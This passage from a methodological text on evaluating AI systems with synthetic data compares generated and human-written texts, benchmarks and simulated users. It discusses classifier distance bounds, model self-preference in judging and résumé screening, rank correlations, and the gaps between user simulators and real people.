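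Two sources can have the same overlap and still reveal the state through different clues. Training the classifier on one source and testing it on the other shows whether they do. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) reports such a test, in which models had to work out from a clinic letter how often a patient had seizures. Models trained only on real letters did well on other real letters but much worse on synthetic ones. Models trained on 15,000 synthetic letters did well on both, and in several settings they beat the models trained on real letters. So models learned clues from the synthetic letters that also work on real ones, but the synthetic letters also contained something that models trained on real letters hadn't learned to handle. Part of the drop may come from a different mix of answers, since 163 of the 300 real test letters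 didn't give a usable frequency.

How quickly a classifier learns generated texts can also suggest whether they differ from human ones. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) found that, in ten classification tasks, classifiers learned synthetic training texts faster than real ones and were more prone to overfit them, probably because the synthetic ones were less varied.

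Quality filters can cause the same problem. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated conversations between doctors and heart patients, had a model score them for consistency and clarity, and sent back for revision any that scored below the average for real conversations. Roughly half the real conversations would presumably have failed that test. Before using a filter, a tester should run it on human texts and loosen it if it rejects more than a few.

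### Training a classifier to tell the sources apart

To measure resemblance, a tester can train a classifier to sort human texts from generated ones. Let A be the set of texts that the classifier calls human. If it sees equal numbers from each source, all written for state s, then

Accuracy = ½ p(A|s) + ½ [1 − q(A|s)] = ½ + ½ [p(A|s) − q(A|s)]

The last bracket compares the two sources on a single set of texts, so it can't exceed the total variation distance. Therefore

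TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this inequality to audit synthetic data. The two sides are equal for the best possible classifier.

Suppose a tester holds back 200 human and 200 generated messages, all urgent, and trains a classifier on others. The classifier labels 164 of the held-back human messages as human (82%), and also 52 of the generated ones (26%). Its accuracy is (164 + 148) / 400 = 78%, and the estimated lower bound on the distance is 0.82 − 0.26 = 0.56. The standard error is 0.04, so the tester can be 95% confident that the distance is at least 0.49. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) develops more general bounds that allow for sampling error.

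Generated and human texts have to be compared separately for each state. Suppose half the generated messages are urgent but only 10% of the human ones are, and that within each state the generated texts match the human ones perfectly. Given equal numbers of both, a classifier that called every urgent message generated and every other message human would be right 70% of the time. That would suggest a distance of at least 0.4, when the true distance within each state is zero. Pooling the states can also hide a real difference, which is worse. If the generator wrote calm messages for urgent patients and urgent messages for everyone else, a pool drawn half from urgent patients would look just like a human pool with the same mix, although every label was wrong.

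Low classifier accuracy is much weaker evidence than high accuracy. For example, a classifier that only counts words can't detect that the generator always puts the main symptom first. Tao and colleagues also show, for bell-shaped distributions, that the distance between them is easier to estimate when it is large. Accuracy near 50%, which testers hope for, is therefore the hardest result to trust, and no one should rely on it until several different kinds of classifier have produced it.

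In practice, classifiers can often tell model text from human text. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their classifier was right at least 85% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 0.7. After they improved the prompts and picked the least detectable of 20 candidate replies, it was still right 70–80% of the time. Picking replies this way also moved their meaning further from what the person had written. A tester who selects texts to fool a classifier may therefore change their content, and should check again afterwards that they fit their states.

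Most of these models were small, and newer ones may do better. Training models on human text has had mixed results. Pagan and colleagues found that it sometimes made replies easier to detect, but in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), the models trained this way produced the text closest to human posts.

A large distance between generated and human text doesn't invalidate a test if the system's actions still match on both. It still helps to know which features distinguish the two, because a tester can vary them in the next prompt and see whether the system's decisions change. In Pagan and colleagues' study, these features included length, emojis, and how toxic or emotional a reply was.

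### Human readers and model judges

Many studies ask people whether a text seems human. The inequality for classifiers also applies to these readers, using the share of human texts they call human minus the share of generated texts they call human. A small difference may mean that the texts are alike, or only that the readers don't know what to look for.

Lai and colleagues asked four senior physicians to judge whether patient records were written by people or generated. Across 112 judgements, the physicians thought that people had written 75.0% of the real records and 60.7% of the generated ones. If the judgements were split evenly between the two kinds, as the percentages suggest, the 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to 31 percentage points. The physicians tended to attribute complete, orderly records to people and incomplete or muddled ones to a machine. One complained that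 a real record never named a drug that the patient had stopped for three days. The physicians agreed with each other almost perfectly, which suggests that they shared a rule, though it often gave the wrong answer.

They also rated the generated records as more complete than the real ones (4.00 versus 3.15 out of 5). Lai and colleagues acknowledge an "idealization bias". This is a serious fault when testing a triage tool, because missing information is part of what makes real triage difficult. A blind test of realism won't reveal it if readers think tidy records look human.

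Lopes and Félix (2026), in *LusoClin*, found a similar confusion with clinical notes in Portuguese. Pairs of doctors and medical students agreed no more often than chance about which notes were real (kappa was −0.04). They agreed on only six of the real notes, and called four of those synthetic. The sample is tiny, and the real notes may have looked odd to the readers because the notes were Brazilian and the readers were at a Portuguese university. The generated notes were also more predictable to two language models than the real ones were. Lopes and Félix count this as a sign of quality, but in a test set it suggests that the generated notes are too typical.

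In the virtual-patient study, the result depended heavily on what readers knew to look for. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues gave 50 psychology students ten dialogues with human patients and ten with GPT-4o. Half the students also received a one-paragraph hint that a computer tends to be more formal, avoids "um" and repeated words, and sometimes gives longer answers. Accuracy in telling the two kinds of dialogue apart was 55.0% without the hint and 68.3% with it. Both groups read the same dialogues, so the hint raised the estimated lower bound on the distance from 0.10 to about 0.36.

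| Study | Readers | Human texts called human | Generated texts called human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Physicians | 75% | 61% | 14 points |
| Lopes and Félix, notes with two votes | Doctors and medical students | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, no hint | Psychology students | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, hint | Psychology students | 85% | 48% | 36 points |

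The human patients in that study were doctors playing a part, so even a perfect match would not show that GPT-4o sounds like someone who is ill. A companion study, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared ten models with the same kind of actor. The actors used 12.9 words per reply, while the models ranged from 11.8 to 89.7. Every model used too few interjections and kept its replies too close to the doctor's question, and on average the models expressed more fear, disgust and sadness than the actors. No model was closest to the actors on every measure, so a single realism score would have hidden most of these differences.

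Classifiers seem to detect generated social media text better than people do. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to pick the real Reddit discussion from a pair, and concludes that language models can write realistic discussions. Pagan and colleagues' classifier easily distinguished generated Reddit replies from real ones. The two studies used different texts, but their results fit the hint experiment, since training gives a classifier thousands of hints.

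Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues had three experts and the language model DeepSeek-V2 score 50 real and 50 generated conversations on four aspects of quality, each out of 10.

| Judge | Real conversations | Generated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 9.67–10 | 7.51–8.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.78–9.18 | 8.40–9.06 |

The experts rated the generated conversations clearly below the real ones, but a tester who had used only the model's ratings would have concluded that they were nearly as good. The experts' scores aren't a fixed standard either. In another part of the study, which compared the system with weaker versions of itself, human judges gave its conversations 9.17 to 9.56. Judges may be more generous when the alternatives are worse, so a realism rating means little unless the same people rate human texts at the same time.

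Those human texts should also be unedited. Li and colleagues removed filler words and small talk from the transcripts they used to build their patients. That makes sense for extracting symptoms, but a tester who compares generated text with a cleaned transcript will not notice that the generated text lacks fillers.

Readers who judge one text at a time can't see whether the whole set varies enough. The real conversations in Li and colleagues' data averaged 34 turns (standard deviation 12). A generated sample of the same size averaged 43 (standard deviation 4). Each generated conversation might pass for a real one, but the set contains hardly any of the very short or very long conversations that patients have. Comparing simple counts, such as length, spelling mistakes and number of symptoms, would reveal this in a few minutes.

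### Syn-STARTS against expert-written cases

Hagiwara and colleagues compared their generated cases with TRIAGE, a public set that Kirch and colleagues compiled from START training materials. Three doctors each saw 20 pairs, with one case from each source and both of the same triage colour, and tried to pick the generated one. They couldn't do so reliably, but 20 pairs make a weak test. A doctor needs 15 right answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and one who can spot the generated case 70% of the time will score below 15 in 58% of such tests.

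Hagiwara and colleagues then had six language models sort the 54 adult cases in TRIAGE and ten generated sets with the same mix of colours.

| Model | Correct on expert-written cases | Correct on generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% |
| Average | 57.5% | 71.2% |

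The correlation between the two columns is 0.92, and Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that the generated cases are a trustworthy substitute. Six models are very few for that conclusion. The usual interval for a correlation r uses the transformation z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.59 and the standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.46 to 2.72, which corresponds to correlations from 0.43 to 0.99. The result also depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which does badly on both sets. Without it, the correlation is 0.55 and the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.96.

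A correlation also doesn't measure shifts in level. If every model had scored 20 points higher on the generated cases, the correlation would have been 1. The average score actually rose by 14 points, but unevenly. Claude Opus 4's error rate fell from 34% on the expert-written cases to 8% on the generated ones. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 tied on the expert-written cases but were 27 points apart on the generated ones. GPT-4 led on the expert-written cases but trailed Claude Opus 4 and Mixtral on the generated ones. Because there were only 54 expert-written cases, each score on them has a margin of error of about 13 points. This makes the order of the leading models uncertain, but Claude Opus 4's 26-point rise is far too large to be noise.

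The generated cases were probably easier because the prompt required each description to summarise the vital signs that justified the colour, and the checks then removed any description that didn't match. The generated sets also had a smaller vocabulary, with about 187 different words in 54 cases compared with 310 in the expert-written set, although the descriptions were about equally long. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that strict checking limits variety. Doctors who compare two cases at a time can't see this lack of variety across a set.

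The mix of colours also affected some scores, which is another form of the base-rate error described earlier. When Hagiwara and colleagues used equal numbers of each colour, which raised the share of black cases from 6% to 25%, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 85% to 78% and GPT-4's from 85% to 81%. The other four models showed no significant change. The evidence for GPT-4's drop is weak (p = 0.04, with six models tested), but GPT-3.5's drop is clear.

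The expert-written cases in TRIAGE are an imperfect standard because they come from materials meant to teach the START rules, not from disasters. In a disaster, a rescuer may be unable to count breaths, and the casualties all come from one incident. Even a perfect match with TRIAGE would show only that the generated cases resemble training exercises.

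## Comparing scores on generated and human-written tests

To measure how much a system's score would change if people had written the test, researchers run the same systems on a generated test and a human-written one, as Hagiwara and colleagues did with Syn-STARTS. Checking the texts alone can't show this. Few researchers make this comparison in the fields where simulated cases are most attractive. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys systems trained on generated medical conversations and messages, and finds that most studies tested them only on more generated text. The best evidence comes from question answering and search, where large human-written tests already exist.

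Replacing a human-written test with a generated one can shift the systems' scores, change their order, or both. A *rank correlation* measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 if both tests rank the systems identically, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. One version, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so if the tests order one pair differently, τ is 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67.

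### Valid questions that are easier to answer

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. After several rounds of prompt revision, 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions followed the original guidelines. Language-processing researchers who saw generated and human-written items side by side judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones.

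Gill and colleagues then kept the valid generated items for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the answer, and ran five models on both the generated and the human-written versions. The CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers. The DROP scores, also out of 100, measure how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
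|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated version. On DROP, scores rose by an average of 21 points, but the order of the models didn't change. On CondaQA, the average rise was only 7 points, but six of the ten pairs of models changed order, and GPT-4o went from last to first. The order stayed the same on DROP because the rises were more even (17 to 24 points, compared with 0 to 14 on CondaQA) and because the models' scores on the human-written version were further apart to begin with.

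Some of the reversals may be noise. CondaQA also groups four versions of a passage around one question and counts the group as correct only if the model gets all four right. On this measure, Llama 3.3 came first on the human-written test, with 51%, and last on the generated one, with 36%. But judging from the percentages, each test has only about 44 groups, so the 15-point fall has a standard error of about 10 points.

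The filter on annotators' agreement may explain part of the rise in scores, because people probably disagree more often about hard questions. Prior exposure can't explain the rise. Both human-written tests are public, and a model that had seen them in training would score higher on them.

Generated cases aren't always easier, though. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares 13 models on cases where the documents they receive conflict. The models detected 36% of 27 natural conflicts and 32% of 282 generated ones, which is not a significant difference. Their average score for keeping to the facts in the documents was 0.83 on the natural conflicts and 0.68 on the generated ones. The similar detection rates are weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard, since a few unusual cases among the 27 could shift the scores of all 13 models together.

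### The same documents, thirteen generators

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, measured how much the choice of generator matters. They took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. They had 13 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each write new questions about the passages, then compared the models' scores on the generated and human-written questions.

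With multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation with the human-written tests was 0.92 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions, 0.80 when GPT-4.1 did, and 0.25 when the smallest Llama did. A mixture of questions from five generators reached 0.91. The paper's other main figure, 0.74, measures how closely the scores themselves, rather than the rankings, agree for each model on each dataset when the mixture supplies the questions.

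A stronger model isn't necessarily a better generator. The small model Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.89, higher than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek found that very long questions tend to inflate scores, probably because the extra detail points towards the answer. But the human-written CondaQA questions tended to be longer than the generated ones, so making generated questions as long as human ones won't reliably make them as hard.

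These correlations make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the 13 models differ widely in ability, and almost any sensible test would rank a large recent model above a 3-billion-parameter one. Second, Llama 4 Maverick, the best generator, also helped produce the reference test. It rewrote most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and supplied most of the wrong options, although using other models for the rewriting made little difference. The order of the better generators is also uncertain, because with only 13 models a correlation of 0.92 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.98.

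Agreement was mostly lower when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing one. The mixture's rank correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.61, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.89 to 0.48. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the best generator for these questions, at 0.85. A generator that works well for one type of question may therefore work less well for another.

In a harder test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote questions from textbooks in six subjects. The ranking on these questions correlated at 0.83 with the ranking on the matching parts of MMLU-Pro, a widely used human-curated exam. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of the questions by hand and found that 9 were badly formed or had a wrong answer.

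### Retrieval settings and language models

Many firms connect a language model to a collection of documents. The software finds passages related to a question and passes them to the model, which writes the answer. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested such systems on four collections, using 100 questions that GPT-4o wrote from each collection's documents. They also used human questions, which came from two public datasets and from users of two internal tools at the software company Pega.

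In one experiment, all the systems used the same language model and differed only in retrieval. They gave the model one passage, up to five, up to ten, or the top ten regardless of how well they matched. The systems' rankings on generated and human questions mostly agreed, with an average τ of 0.84 on a measure that counts phrases shared with the reference answer and 0.67 on two other measures of similarity. But this ranking was fairly easy to get right, because supplying more passages usually improved the answers to both kinds of question.

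Generated and human-written questions gave different results on whether one passage is enough. On a measure of how well the retrieved passages suit the question, the average τ was only 0.08. GPT-4o had written each generated question from a single document, and the top passage usually contained the answer. Most of the human question sets showed a clear loss when the system passed along only one passage. A firm that relied on this measure and generated questions might set the limit on passages too low.

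The other experiment held retrieval constant and compared five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The rankings differed substantially, and τ was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure, meaning that more pairs of models switched order than kept it. Van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. The generated questions were simpler and more specific than most of the human ones, and GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because GPT-4o wrote every generated question. The human tests also contained some model-written text, because Pega's experts had edited answers that a model first wrote.

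### When one model has several roles

A language model can write the test, run inside the system being tested, and judge the answers. If the same model or a closely related one does more than one of these jobs, the system may gain an advantage that it won't have with real cases. The test may be written in a way the system handles well, the system's mistakes may match mistakes in the answer key, and the judge may give higher scores to the system's style.

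Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the first two effects in *Silencer*. Seven models wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. They then compared this ratio with the one on human-written tests. On average, a model's ratio on its own test was too high by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. If the reference group averages 70%, an excess of 0.10 equals 7 percentage points of accuracy.

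They then changed one factor at a time. When a model reworded human-written mathematics questions, its ratio rose by 0.02. Letting the model choose the topics raised the ratio by about the same amount. When the model supplied the answer key to human-written questions, the ratio rose by 0.09, because the model repeated mistakes that were in its key and they were marked correct. A tester who draws the hidden state before generating the text avoids most of this last effect, because the draw determines the correct answer.

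In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also used the models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four less widely used languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text ranked its translations. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better.

| Translator | Gemini writes and judges | GPT writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
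|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude had the best rank in the table on its own test, but came last on the other two models' tests. To see how much of this advantage came from the texts alone, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the judges with a separate program that scores translations. Claude's advantage on its own texts shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 of a rank, and GPT's only from 0.29 to 0.24. So most of Claude's advantage came from its judging, and most of GPT's from the texts.

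The advantage was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, probably because their English texts were more varied. In a separate test with chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no advantage in English, but GPT ranked itself about 0.2 better than the other models ranked it in English, Korean and Bemba. Using English text therefore reduces the risk of this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

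*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) gives weaker evidence of bias towards systems built on language models than its conclusion suggests. It analyses a 2023 competition between search systems. People wrote 51 of the queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Both human assessors and GPT-4 labelled the relevance of the results. Systems generally scored higher with generated queries or labels, and the paper concludes that systems built on language models are often overrated. In its regression, GPT-4's labels gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.03 on one measure that runs from 0 to 1, but no significant increase on another. The labels slightly lowered the scores of systems that combined GPT with T5. The regression doesn't test whether GPT-4's queries favour GPT-based systems, and the only evidence that they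 do is plots of the scores for those 18 queries. Rankings of the systems based on generated data still agreed moderately to well with the human-based rankings.

### Screeners that prefer model-written résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models became common. Several models each wrote a replacement for the opening summary, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models preferred their own text by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, choosing its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

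When the alternative came from another model, the preference was weaker and less consistent. Both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over GPT-4o's. Much of a model's apparent preference for its own writing may therefore be a preference for model-written text in general.

This matters most when a tester mixes sources. Suppose a firm has many real résumés from unqualified people but few from qualified people, so it adds generated résumés for the qualified group. A screener that just gives higher scores to model-written text will then seem good at finding qualified applicants. If both groups' résumés come from the same source, this bias can't separate the groups, although it may still raise the share of applicants who pass a fixed cut-off.

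Instructing the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. A majority vote with two small models that had little or no such preference reduced it further, to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3. These changes are worth considering for a screener in use, but a tester should apply them only if the firm will too, because otherwise the test measures a different screener from the one the firm will use.

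### Separating ability from home advantage

In a *crossed design*, several models write test cases and every system is tested on all of them. Suppose a firm is comparing two résumé screeners, one built on model A and the other on model B. A, B and a third, unrelated model, C, each write 1,000 résumés from the same feature tables. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Written by A | Written by B | Written by C |
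|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| Screener B | 85% | 89% | 85% |
| A's lead | +7 | −5 | −2 |

If one writer's résumés are easier for both screeners, both scores rise and the lead stays about the same. The leads differ here because each screener does better on résumés from its own model. Neither has this home advantage on C's résumés, where B leads by 2 points. A's home advantage is therefore 7 − (−2) = 9 points, and B's is −2 − (−5) = 3 points.

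A firm would choose the wrong screener if it used only A's résumés, or if it averaged the first two columns, which would put A ahead by 1 point. From those columns, the firm can calculate only the sum of the two home advantages, 12 points, and averaging cancels them only if they are equal. With 1,000 résumés from each writer, a lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so A's home advantage of 9 points is clear, but confirming B's lead of 2 points would take more résumés.

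If C's résumés also suit one of the screeners, the calculation will be wrong, so several unrelated generators are better than one. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics tests, improving each generator's questions and answers reduced the self-advantage only from 0.12 to 0.10. Mixing tests from several generators then reduced it to 0.02 and raised the correlation with scores on the human-written test from 0.84 to 0.92. When a model judges the outputs, as it may for a customer-service agent, the tester has to vary the judge too.

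### A style that unrelated models share

Language models from different companies can still write more like each other than like people. Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, from Stanford's HumanLM project, compared human replies to Reddit posts with replies from GPT-4o mini. Qwen3-8B, a model from a different company, predicted GPT-4o mini's replies about as well as its own. The human replies were much less predictable and varied far more. Résumés written by an unrelated model can therefore make a comparison between two language models fairer, but may still favour both models over a screener that counts keywords.

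Wu and Khatua also trained one model on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement-learning method and amount of computing power. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the model's reply and the one in the data. The reward rose steadily for the model trained on generated replies but barely changed for the one trained on real replies. Anyone who had tried the method only on generated replies would have concluded that it worked.

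The reward may have stayed flat partly because of how people write. Some of the real commenters mocked the post, others wrote about their feelings, and no method could predict which reply a particular post would get. A model could learn to produce the right mixture of replies and still rarely match the one in the data. The experiment therefore shows that a gain on generated text may not carry over to real text, but it does not show that the method learned nothing about people. The project later used real data, and *HumanLM* (2026) presents the resulting simulator and a benchmark built on 66,000 real contexts.

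### Comparisons that have held up

Rankings have changed least when the systems shared a language model and differed in one setting, as in the retrieval experiment, or when they were far apart in ability. For example, Gemini, GPT and Claude each ranked itself first, but they agreed on the order of three weaker open models. Their agreement doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way, but it suggests that home advantage matters less when no system is related to the generator and the systems differ greatly in quality.

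Rankings also stay fairly similar when a model replaces the human labels but the queries and documents stay the same. *NormasTCU* (2026) reports a τ of 0.79 to 0.87 between rankings of 15 search systems under model-made and reference labels, with systems scored by how many of their first ten results are relevant. Human annotators also disagree, and one annotator's labels moved the third-best system to ninth. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) reports rank correlations of at least 0.91 on one collection of general questions and one of financial questions, but only 0.64 to 0.82 on a COVID-19 collection labelled by specialists.

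The clearest reversals came from comparing language models of similar ability on questions that another model had written. A firm choosing which leading model to build its screener on is making this kind of comparison. If it has already chosen the model and is deciding whether to send it whole résumés or only the work history, the retrieval results give more reason to trust a generated test. Even then, the generated résumés must spread the relevant facts across their sections as real ones do, or the test may lead to the same mistake about how many passages are enough.

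## Comparing simulated users with people in conversation

In a conversation, each message depends on what the system has just said, whereas a résumé is the same whichever screener receives it. Two triage chatbots that talk to the same patient will therefore receive different text. Because the state-conditional distribution p(x|s) depends on the system as well as the patient, a tester can't collect human conversations once and reuse them for every system. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) notes that a stored reply such as "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense when a new system asks a different question. The usual alternative is a user simulator, which can respond to what each system says.

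### How small differences build up

Suppose that at any point in a conversation, the total variation distance between what a person and a simulator would write next is at most ε. Over T messages from the user, the distance between whole conversations can be as large as

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With a distance of 0.05 per message and eight messages, this comes to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Once the simulator writes something a person wouldn't have, the system's reply changes too, and the conversation may never return to the course it would have taken.

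The simulator also determines what information a patient reveals and when, and this can change which of two systems scores higher. In an invented example, chatbot A asks follow-up questions and gives the right advice to 90% of urgent patients, whatever their first message contains. Chatbot B asks no questions and gives the right advice to 95% of those whose first message contains every important symptom, but to only 40% of the others.

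| | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete first message | 50% | 95% |
| Chatbot A correct | 90% | 90% |
| Chatbot B correct | 67.5% | 92% |

A tester who used only simulated patients would choose B, which gives the wrong advice to about a third of real ones.

People seem to work more gradually than simulated users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* compares 2,124 conversations by 146 people to 1,856 by simulated users, about planning trips, recipes or gifts, or learning a skill. People were more likely to go step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when planning gifts.

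### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned each participant to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

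To test simulated users, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They prompted it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use simple language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It talked to each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

| | Right course of action | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
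| Simulated patient consulting a model | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Person consulting a model | About 43% | Under 34.5% |

People who consulted a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming conditions. The transcripts suggest that people left out information the models needed and didn't use some of what the models told them. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Across all the conversations, the three models named a relevant condition 66 to 73% of the time, but many participants left it out of their final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of the suggestions were correct, and people were not very good at telling which.

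The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right action all ten times or the wrong one all ten times, so the repeats added almost no information. This is mode collapse in the outcomes of whole conversations. Bean and colleagues give a margin of 5.6 percentage points for the 57.3%, calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent. If each of the 30 combinations is counted as one observation instead, the margin for similar scenarios is about 18 points.

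Bean and colleagues then checked whether the simulated scores predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, they fitted a line predicting people's scores from simulated scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios' simulated scores corresponds to a 10-point difference in people's scores.

| Model consulted | Slope for course of action | Slope for naming conditions |
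|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

They describe the simulated scores as only weakly predictive for the course of action. That fairly describes the slopes, but a slope can be small just because the simulated scores jump between 0 and 100% while people's scores vary less. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals from ten scenarios, the slopes in the middle column correspond to correlations of about 0.73, 0.63 and 0.39. The simulated patients therefore gave some indication of which scenarios people would get wrong when choosing a course of action, but exaggerated the differences between scenarios by a factor of three or more. They gave no useful indication for naming conditions.

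GPT-4o could choose the right action in 64.7% of cases without talking to anybody, so telling it to have no medical knowledge may not have made it as uncertain as a layperson. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may give better advice, but that wouldn't make people describe their symptoms more fully.

### 165 customer-service tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared many more simulators. It used τ-bench, a common test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions such as to return one item and get the refund through PayPal. At the end, a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer,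 in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, they built an index from 0 to 100. It starts with countable habits, such as how often a user sends a message of three words or fewer. If the rate is M for the simulator and H for people, the similarity is

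100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Short messages made up 29% of people's messages and 1% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7, on this habit. The researchers averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour: communication style (D1), how the user gives information (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). They added a score for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's, and one for task outcomes:

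Index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + ratings + 100 × (1 − outcome error)] / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with each other in the same way, the score was 92.7.

The table gives examples of the differences in behaviour.

| | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
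| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

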